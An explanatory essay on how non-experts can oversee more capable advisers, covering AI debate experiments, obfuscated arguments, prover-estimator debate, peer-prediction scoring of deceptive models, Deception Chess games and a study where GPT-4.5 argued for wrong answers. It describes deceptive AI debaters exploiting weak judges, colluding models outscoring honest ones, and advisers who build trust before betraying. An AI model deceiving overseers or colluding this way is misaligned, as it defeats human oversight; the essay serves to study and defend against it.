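Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate with human judges in 2022, using reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The judges could look at a story for 90 seconds and then read arguments for two possible answers, with at most one round of rebuttals. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters, who also knew that they wouldn't have to defend their rebuttals.

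Michael and colleagues therefore changed the procedure. Their judges never saw the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, had read the story and could quote short passages, which the judges knew were genuine. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, or "consultant", who had a 50 percent chance of being assigned a wrong answer.

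Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after talking to a consultant. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40 percent of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A rival can expose that kind of omission. The debates were also shorter, and they revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average. But a rival has to be competent to be useful, and in 46 percent of the mistaken verdicts after debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

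*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters. It reports that human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 60 percent without it. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because this could have helped the liars more.

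The judges in these experiments lacked only the text. When a debater quoted the sentence that settled the question, the judge could understand it as well as the debater did. A dental patient could look at the decisive patch of an X-ray and still not know what it meant. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that rivals can expose omissions, but much weaker evidence that they can make up for a judge's lack of skill. (The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment weren't typical non-experts either, because the same people took turns as debaters and judges.)

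Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of questions in 2024, with AI models as both debaters and judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the question themselves when the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see. Debate could even make a judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters, which is when a non-expert most needs help.

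### Judges who already have an opinion

In more recent experiments, human judges answered questions about the real world, on which they may already have held false beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from AI systems that could cite scientific sources. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges were right in each study.

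| What the judges heard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate helped judges, but a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time did not. In Rahman and colleagues' data, when judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49 percent still had the right answer at the end. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6 percent of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser.

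The improvements are modest. After a debate, the judges in Carro and colleagues' study were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. They had started about ten points lower than the judges who heard one adviser, so they had more room to improve. The best results came from combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another brought no additional improvement.

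Neither study tested what happens when the judge can't follow the reasoning. Carro and colleagues say their questions were hard because people didn't know the facts, and that answering them didn't take many steps of reasoning. Their debaters also had to defend whichever statement the researchers assigned. A real liar can choose the falsehood he expects to be hardest to refute, so these results probably make debate look somewhat safer than it is.

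Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The stronger judges could probably have answered many of the questions without a debate, so they had less to gain from one than people did. In other experiments that Carro and colleagues describe, researchers trained AI systems to win debates before a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematical questions, but the debaters also learned to exploit its weaknesses.

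Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An expert advising a non-expert should easily meet that condition. But they also cite a less encouraging study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, which tested several ways for a weaker AI system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every method failed more often as the stronger system improved.

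### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Setting experts against each other can fail even if one of them is honest, skilled and sure that the other is wrong. Around 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. According to Michael and colleagues, they found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument with many parts. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which part contained the mistake. If honest arguments can be just as long and complicated, the judge has no obvious way to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

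Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with an example about prime numbers. A computer can often discover that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For instance, if n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. This test doesn't require finding the factors 3 and 5. More refined tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, even when nobody could find the factors in a reasonable time.

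Suppose that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes that neither debater knows. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a test and knows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that she is wrong about one of the ranges. But the rules require him to say which one, and to do that reliably he would have to find the factor. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of being right, and then Alice divides that range into ten parts and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly lose, even though he is right.

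Outside a formal debate, Bob could show the judge his primality test. But an expert who is convinced that a long economic or medical argument is wrong often has nothing as decisive. He may only know that the conclusion conflicts with everything else he has seen.

The problem arose naturally in Barnes and Christiano's debates, which suggests that it could happen without anyone planning it. Michael and colleagues did not find it a significant problem in theirs, perhaps because their debaters were arguing about short stories, where a few quotations could usually settle the question.

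The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule out the problem, because it assumes debaters who can find any flaw that exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents procedures that don't need this assumption, in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works, so debate would lose much of its advantage.

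### Betting on the parts of an argument

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each one is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a human judge can check. Alice gains points when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she says, and loses points when she gets the direction wrong.

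This changes the outcome of the argument about the 600-digit number. Bob says each of the ten ranges has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor, but there is no chance that all ten contain none. These estimates are consistent because he knows that exactly one range contains the smaller factor but doesn't know which. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't tell which of his estimates is far from the truth. If she picks a range and says 90 percent is too low, she will probably be right, but Bob will have been off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his error on any one part will typically be about 1 point. She gains very little, and she can't defend her original claim that the number is prime.

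Bob could also try to cheat by giving low probabilities to true claims. An honest Alice can then challenge one of them, and keep challenging him until the human judge has to rule. The points at stake increase with each round, so her final win outweighs her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under certain conditions. They also prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from benefiting on average, over many questions, without needing much more computing power than the prover has. The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of parts the prover splits each claim into, so the prover has to split it into only a few at a time. The human judge must also be right about the small claims at the end.

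For an honest prover to win, she must know the answer to every smaller claim that her argument uses. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. An example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose that 40 out of 60 studies did. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority. If each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 20 percent, even if the same mistake affected many of them. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined stability, and three of the authors corrected it.)

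An argument with 20 steps that must all be right is much less stable. If each step has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, exactly one could be wrong every time, so the argument would always fail. This happened in the debate about the 600-digit number, where each of Alice's claims was probably true but one was certain to be false.

The procedure can't distinguish arguments like this from obfuscated ones, so it rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. But an honest dentist may have no better argument. If his diagnosis depended on 20 uncertain readings, he could lose the debate, and his patient would go without a crown she needed.

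## Comparing experts by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction scores experts by how well their reports predict one another. A non-expert can use it without checking anything, whereas the judge in a debate must be able to check at least one small claim. Economists developed the method for surveys, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to AI systems.

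Comparing experts' predictions of one another works because someone who knows more can often predict the mistakes of people who know less, while they usually can't predict her answers. The sceptic used the second point, Vinge's principle, to argue that non-experts can't detect lies. But a non-expert can observe when one expert fails to predict another, and that failure is a clue about which of them knows more.

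### A circle that turns four times

A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3 turns four times. Most people say three, because the large circle's circumference is three times the small one's. But the centre of the small circle stays 4 units from the centre of the large one, so it travels 2π × 4 = 8π. A rolling circle turns once each time its centre travels the length of its own circumference, here 2π, so it turns 8π ÷ 2π = 4 times. Similarly, a coin rolled around another of the same size turns twice, not once. Qiu and colleagues use the puzzle in a talk about their paper, and mention that it appeared in 1982 in the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where the person who set it got the answer wrong.

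Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, put the question to students at top universities. Of 217 answers, 134 were three and only 16 were four, the correct answer, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one. The researchers also asked the students what other people would say. Someone who works out that the answer is four has often thought of three first and can guess that others will stop there, while someone who says three has no particular reason to think of four.

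Suppose Alice answers four and predicts that Bob will say three, while Bob answers three and predicts that Alice will also say three. Alice predicted Bob's answer but he didn't predict hers, so she probably knows more. Anyone can apply this rule without knowing geometry.

For a larger group, Kong and colleagues take each pair of answers and count how many people gave the first and predicted the second. They then choose the ranking that maximizes the sum of the squared counts for pairs whose first answer ranks above the second. If ten people answered four and predicted three, and one person answered three and predicted four, ranking four above three would score 10² = 100, while the reverse would score 1² = 1.

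On the real data, this method ranked the answer "four" highest. Over 152 questions about mathematics, the board game Go, general knowledge and the pronunciation of Chinese characters, its top answer was right 134 times, compared with 116 for the most popular answer, so it made half as many errors. On one question, about the river between China and North Korea, it found the right answer although only three people had given it.

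People who know more can't always predict the answers of people who know less. In a probability puzzle where the correct answer was 41 percent, people who got it right predicted the most common mistake, 80 percent, but not the stranger answers of 12 and 20 percent. People who had answered 80 percent did predict those. Experts may have forgotten, or never known, how beginners go wrong.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

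Dražen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a way to reward honest answers in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and for their own answer they earn

log (share who gave the answer ÷ share that people predicted)

If 30 percent give an answer and people predicted 20 percent, everyone who gave it scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. If people predicted 40 percent, everyone who gave it scores about −0.29. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each should expect to score best by stating it honestly.

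*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, and people who claimed to recognise these lost heavily. The paper concludes that paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same comparison to find the right answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they too expect most people to say yes. The predicted share of "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share, so the rule selects "no".

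Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone can't always settle such a question, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They describe two idealised cases.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Their confidence | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of people who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
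| Right answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. In the Philadelphia case, people know that 95 percent would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67 percent if it weren't, so they predict a number between the two, above 67. In the Columbia case, 67 percent would say yes if Columbia were the capital and 17 percent if it weren't, so their predictions fall below 67. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) describes a similar result, that even the beliefs of infinitely many people don't reveal the answer to a question without very strong assumptions.

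Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for questions about state capitals and 14 percent for general knowledge questions. On the 290 questions for which people stated their confidence, the rule made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2 percent fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though that difference could have been due to chance.

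A false belief can also be surprisingly popular. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (2017) gave the example of homeopathy as a cure for cancer. Suppose 10 percent of people believe in it and correctly expect 10 percent to agree, while everyone else expects only 2 percent to believe in it. The average prediction is 2.8 percent, which is less than the actual 10 percent, so the rule would select the false belief. Armstrong replied that this wouldn't happen if most people knew how many believers there were.

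None of these methods for finding the right answer protects a non-expert against a capable liar. An expert who knows the right answer can predict everyone else's mistakes accurately, and so appear to know the most, while giving a false answer himself.

### Using one answer to predict another

Qiu and colleagues deal with this by not asking the experts for predictions. Another AI system makes the predictions instead, and an expert earns points if his answer helps it. (They call this system the "expert", but it can be much weaker than the systems whose answers it reads, so "predictor" is clearer.) The predictor first estimates how likely Bob is to give the answer he gave. It then reads Alice's answer and estimates again. Alice's score is

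log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log P(Bob's answer)

The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and every predictor, and combines the results.

Suppose two dentists examine X-rays of many teeth, half of which are cracked, and each dentist independently reads 80 percent of them correctly. If both report what they see, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the teeth. A predictor who knows these figures gives each report from the second dentist a probability of 50 percent before hearing from the first. After hearing the first dentist's report, the predictor gives a probability of 68 percent that the second will agree and 32 percent that the second will disagree. The first dentist therefore scores log (0.68 ÷ 0.5) = 0.31 when they agree and −0.45 when they don't.

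| What the first dentist does | How often the second agrees | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what he sees | 68% | 0.07 |
| Says that every tooth is cracked | 50% | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of what he sees | 32% | −0.21 |

Scoring experts by how well they predict one another can reward honesty without anyone checking the facts. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for any number of participants who share the same prior beliefs, no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Stable arrangements in which people lie may also exist, but none gives anyone a higher expected score than honesty does.

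The theorem is about what a participant should do, and doesn't guarantee that honest participants will outscore liars. With an ideal predictor, two participants always tie, because by Bayes' theorem each answer changes the probability of the other by the same factor. If the first dentist called every tooth cracked, both dentists would average −0.07. If a third, honest dentist joined them, the liar would stay at −0.07, but each honest dentist would average about zero, because they would gain from each other what they lost to the liar.

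### Small models that catch larger ones

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. They hid the answer key from the scoring system and used it only to measure the results. The models dated from 2024 and ranged from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

The first experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model that had become less accurate after training on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Training instead on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge, which read each answer and graded it directly, worked less well.

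Other experiments compared copies of the same model that were instructed either to be honest or to write false but convincing answers. Peer prediction separated the two groups better as the participants grew larger relative to the predictor, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the predictor's size. A judge model that graded the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

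This is surprising, because a wide capability gap weakens most other ways of catching a lie. Qiu and colleagues explain it by comparing the predictor to a juror who hears from an informant. The less able the juror is to work out the answer alone, the more they rely on the testimony. An honest informant then helps more and a dishonest one does more damage, so their scores are easier to tell apart.

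The trend has exceptions. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 54 percent of questions when both copies were the same model as the predictor, and on 80 percent when they had 3 billion parameters. But with a 3-billion-parameter predictor and 7-billion-parameter copies, the honest copy scored higher on only 44 percent of questions, which is worse than chance.

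The method was also less successful at identifying correct answers. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency check | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
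| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, answers with higher peer-prediction scores were more likely to be wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded answers directly did better than peer prediction with a predictor of any size. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low. When they averaged the results by subject, the overall correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.50. It reached 0.80 in mathematics but was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

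These results support using peer prediction in subjects that depend on reasoning, when the experts are far more capable than any judge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a predictor by trying several on a few tasks with known answers. A non-expert who has no such tasks can't tell in advance whether her case is like the one with the 80 percent result or the one with the 44 percent result.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

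The proof assumes that participants want a high score, but Charmoli would have accepted a slightly lower one to sell a crown. The score affects an AI system's behaviour more directly when the system is trained on it. The method also detected deceptive models that had never been trained on the score, which is encouraging but doesn't follow from the theorem.

It also assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues relax this in a second theorem, which allows beliefs to differ within limits if there are enough participants and predictors. Suppose, for example, that no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of about 2.7, and that people's prior probabilities differ by no more than that factor. To guarantee with 95 percent probability that nobody gains more than 0.1 points by lying about a four-choice question, the theorem requires nearly 1,500 participants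 and as many predictors. The main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single predictor. Groups that small may work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Both theorems cover the case where one participant lies and the others are honest. If the two dentists instead agree to call every tooth cracked, and the predictor still expects honest reports, each earns 0.31 points per tooth, more than four times the honest score. If the predictor learns of the agreement, it can predict their reports without help and their scores fall to zero. The non-expert therefore depends on the predictor to notice the collusion.

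Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model lost points, but two or three outscored the honest models. A 0.36-billion-parameter predictor did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The deceptive models had the same instruction to deceive but hadn't agreed on a story, so the experiment probably understates what real colluders could do.

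Experts who share a false belief can have the same effect without conspiring. Suppose that half of all teeth have old fillings, that fillings have nothing to do with cracks, and that two dentists sincerely believe every tooth with an old filling needs a crown. They always agree, so each report doubles the probability of the other, and each dentist earns log 2 = 0.69. That is ten times what careful dentists earn by looking for cracks, and it stays the same even if the predictor knows what they are doing. A third dentist who reported only whether she saw a crack would earn nothing, because her report wouldn't help predict theirs. She could do better by adding that the tooth has an old filling and that the others will therefore recommend a crown, much as Alice can answer four and predict three. But if all the dentists share the mistake, nobody will add this. Prelec and colleagues accept the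 same limit for their rule, which finds the best answer given the evidence people have, even if that evidence is misleading.

### A fact that only one expert knows

An expert may gain nothing by revealing something that nobody else knows. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues consider a fact that Alice knows and that is unrelated to anything Bob or the predictor knows. Disclosing it can't help the predictor guess Bob's answer, so Alice gets no points for it.

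They address both this problem and collusion by making the group large and diverse. Alice then can't be sure she is the only one who knows the fact, and colluders have to recruit more people. But the talk describes the answers to both problems as "more like heuristics than robust solutions", and its author is "not satisfied" with either. The paper also lists collusion as an unsolved problem.

A larger group of experts helps only if someone in it might know the fact being concealed. Asking more dentists to look at Charmoli's photographs of broken teeth would not have exposed his lie, because their honest answers would have agreed with it.

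## Identifying the liar and rejecting the bad advice

A non-expert can learn whom to suspect by comparing experts, but she still has to decide whether to follow each piece of advice. For example, she should reject an honest dentist's advice if it is based on a misread X-ray, but take a dishonest dentist's advice to floss.

It can even make sense to follow someone who is probably lying. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, imagine a player who may open one of N doors, only one of which has a prize behind it. Her adviser knows where the prize is, but he may want her to miss it. If she guesses, her chance of finding it is 1/N. If she follows him, her chance is p, the probability that he is friendly. She should therefore follow him whenever

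p > 1/N

Suppose a player must find the prize behind one of ten doors, and her adviser, who knows where it is, is 80 percent likely to be hostile. She wins 20 percent of the time if she follows his advice and 10 percent of the time if she guesses. Following him is safe because she loses nothing by opening a wrong door, but a patient who follows a hostile dentist can lose a healthy tooth.

The possibility of serious harm also makes it harder for an adviser to prove that he is friendly. Suppose first that no door hides anything harmful. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors in turn, and the adviser recommends one each time. A friendly adviser points to the great prize first. A hostile adviser won't, because he would be giving her the great prize just for a chance to cheat her of the small one. So if she finds the great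 prize first, she can trust his next recommendation.

Now suppose one door has a trap behind it that goes off only if she opens that door second. The trap would do her far more harm than the great prize is worth. A hostile adviser is willing to give her the great prize if it makes her trust him about the second door. Miller and colleagues conclude that he can copy anything a friendly adviser might do to earn her trust.

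### Chess advisers who want you to lose

Miller and colleagues proposed studying this problem with chess programs that advise a far weaker player. They would train two kinds of program, one to help her win and the other to make her lose. She would know the odds of getting each kind, but not which one she had.

Friendly advisers would be rare enough that the player would do better to ignore every suggestion than to follow every one. Suppose she wins half her games alone, 99 percent if she obeys a friendly adviser and none if she obeys a hostile one. If 40 percent of advisers are friendly, she wins about 40 percent of her games by always obeying. If she wins more than half, she must be telling good suggestions from bad at least some of the time, even if she never works out which kind of adviser she has.

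A hostile adviser's job is harder than it may seem, because his suggestion has to look good to the chess player but turn out badly a few moves later. He therefore needs to understand how people see chess positions as well as how to play. If the player notices the flaw in time, she will stop listening to him. If he gives her too many strong moves to win her trust, she may reach a position she can win without him.

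A friendly adviser can also have trouble being believed. The best move sometimes looks absurd to the player, and a hostile adviser can make all the same assurances. The friendly adviser may therefore do better to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player can see is good.

### The first game of Deception Chess

In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested a similar experiment with human advisers. A weak chess player would get advice from three stronger ones, two of whom were lying. If the advice still helped, people might be able to get useful alignment research from AI systems they couldn't trust. A LessWrong user called Zane organised two games and described the first in *Deception Chess* (2023).

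The weak player was called Alex, and Zane put his rating very roughly at 800 to 900. The advisers, rated about 1500 to 1600, were Zane, who was honest, and two liars, aphyer and Adam Yedidia. Someone else had assigned the roles and told each adviser privately. The opponent was a chess program, Komodo 12, which Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. In the usual rating system, a player rated d points below her opponent should average

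1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Alex was about 400 points weaker than Komodo, so he should have averaged 1/11, or 0.09.

He won. Adam admitted towards the end that he was a liar, which left Alex to choose between Zane and aphyer. Alex thought there was a 70 percent chance that aphyer was the honest one.

Alex explained that he had concentrated on judging the moves and hadn't set out to test the advisers. He often recognised a suggested move as good when he wouldn't have thought of it himself. He avoided positions that looked risky, even when advisers strongly recommended them, and gave a lot of weight to moves that all three supported. That last rule makes sense, because one of the three was honest, so a move they all supported was at worst an honest mistake. (A liar who understood the rule could undermine it by objecting to good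 moves.)

But Alex had little bad advice to reject. According to *Deception Chess*, aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build up trust and betray Alex later. He did gain Alex's trust. At one point the other two advisers recommended a move, aphyer remarked that he might play a different one, and Alex played aphyer's without discussing it. Komodo's position then collapsed before aphyer could do any real damage. Aphyer thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if the game had lasted another 15 moves. One of the risks Miller and colleagues had described is that a liar may help his victim into a winning position while he waits to betray him.

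Adam lied more openly and had some success. Alex followed his advice to advance a pawn, which was White's first big mistake, and Zane didn't see the problem either.

On move 21, Zane wanted Alex to move his queen to the middle of the board. Aphyer thought this was clearly the best move, so he invented a warning that the queen might get trapped and suggested that Zane was plotting to help Black. Alex played a more cautious move. A chess engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, and aphyer concluded that his warning had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

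Nine moves later, Zane recommended a sacrifice that he thought would win easily. Alex refused it because it looked so suspicious, but won anyway. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should keep quiet about good moves that look like tricks. One reader suggested that Zane say he preferred one move but was recommending another because the first looked suspicious. That seems better, since an honest adviser who hides his real opinion is acting more like the liars.

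### The second game

The other game had a much wider capability gap. Max Thibodeaux was new to chess, and his advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Conor Bekaert was honest, while Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were lying. They played against Komodo 10, a weaker version of the program. Its official rating was 1400, which Zane considered inflated.

On move 22, Blake told Max to take a rook with his knight. Conor insisted that this would be a horrible blunder. The group was short of time, and Max took the rook immediately. Komodo then took his queen and checkmated him on move 34.

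Max said after the game that he was sure Blake had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when Zane told him there were two, he correctly named Henri as the second with 90 percent confidence. So Max identified the liars much better than Alex had, yet he took a liar's advice at the decisive moment. He may have become sure about Blake only after losing his queen, when it was too late to help.

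The flaw in Blake's advice wasn't difficult to understand. Anyone who knows how a queen moves can see that White's queen was attacking Max's. Zane mainly blamed the lack of time. Max was often afraid to think for long in case he ran out later, and Blake took advantage of this.

Zane also noticed that the advisers could rarely discuss more than one or two moves ahead with Max, so they talked about general strategy instead. Conor found it harder to show there that his suggestions were better than the liars'. Zane worried that the liars seemed to have a greater advantage when the capability gap was wider. A reader who doubted that debate could make AI safe agreed, because both sides can appeal to general principles when the right move depends on details that a beginner can't see.

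### How much two games prove

Two games can't show much about either ability. If each player had a 9 percent chance of winning without help, there was a 17 percent chance that at least one of them would win. Alex also faced an opponent that gave away pawns for no reason, and his advisers weren't much stronger players than he was. Aphyer thought he had played his role too badly for the game to show much about a superhuman AI.

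More time might have made the liars' job much harder. One reader pointed out that a player could, without using any judgement of his own, ask two advisers who disagreed to play out the position against each other and see whether the disputed move lost. Zane wanted to rule this out because people can't test an AI system's plan that way. He compared it to trying the plan in another galaxy to see if the world got destroyed.

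Readers disagreed about whether Max's confusion made his game a poor test. He had trouble with chess notation, and on at least one move he pushed a different pawn from the one his advisers had recommended. Zane called the confusion and the limited time confounders, but one reader replied that they belonged in the experiment because people who supervise AI research will also be confused and short of time.

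Another reader objected that a beginner who kept mixing up the notation would lose even if all three advisers were honest. He compared it to giving a hard programming task to his grandmother, who has never written code. The first reader answered that good advisers should prevent such mistakes, for instance by pausing to explain the notation. If the honest adviser doesn't dare to suggest a pause because nobody will trust him, that is a harm caused by having liars in the group.

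Both sides have a point, and a control group could settle much of the argument. The organiser could give one group of beginners three honest advisers and another group one honest adviser and two liars. The first group's losses would show how much harm confusion does without deception, and the difference between the groups would show how much the liars add.

Readers also suggested using separate positions instead of whole games. In a long game, the player can see which adviser's earlier suggestions turned out well, which makes the liars easier to catch. The positions would have to depend on strategy, because a player can check a short tactical line himself.

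Zane never organised a third game. Someone later suggested that language models with access to chess engines of different strengths could play all five roles, allowing thousands of games. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) measured the effect of honest advice in a related experiment, in which a strong engine suggested a few moves to a weaker one. One well-timed suggestion raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to as much as 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. If one suggestion can matter that much, a liar presumably needs to give only one bad one, so aphyer's plan to wait was reasonable.

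### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested similar questions on hundreds of people. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and could change their answers. The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

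The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students found out the right answer after each conversation, while others never did.

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, with 420, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. The table shows how often students who talked with the adviser switched to its answer on the fifth question.

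| Adviser's record | Unsure, told the answers | Unsure, not told | Sure and right, told | Sure and right, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Students who never learned the answers trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times (38 versus 48 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance). When students did learn the answers, they relied much less on the bad adviser.

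But learning the answers could also hurt the students. In the third experiment, 67 percent of those who had seen the adviser get four questions right then let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had heard the same kind of advice without learning that it was right. This adviser behaved just as a patient deceiver would, telling the truth four times and then arguing for a falsehood. Learning that its earlier answers were right seems to have made the falsehood more persuasive.

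The students also resembled Max. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser knew it was unreliable. They rated how often it had said incorrect things at an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right adviser. Yet 61 percent accepted its final answer, more than the roughly 40 percent that Jones and colleagues estimated would have switched by chance.

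The students also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. They rated the possibility that it had made mistakes at 5.7 and the possibility that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. A student can stop listening without knowing which is true, but she would need to know to decide whether the adviser might be reliable on a subject where it had no reason to mislead her.

### What protected people

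Students resisted false answers better when they had some knowledge of their own. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, students were discussing questions they felt confident about. When they were wrong and the adviser argued for the truth, 84 percent switched. When they were right and it argued for a falsehood, 57 percent switched. They therefore rejected 43 percent of the false answers and 16 percent of the true ones, a ratio of 2.7. (These are rates for rejecting answers. The students weren't asked to call anything a lie.)

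The advantage disappeared on questions students felt unsure about. On the fifth question of the first experiment, they rejected 18 percent of the false answers and 24 percent of the true ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. This result is the more worrying one because people usually consult experts about things they are unsure of.

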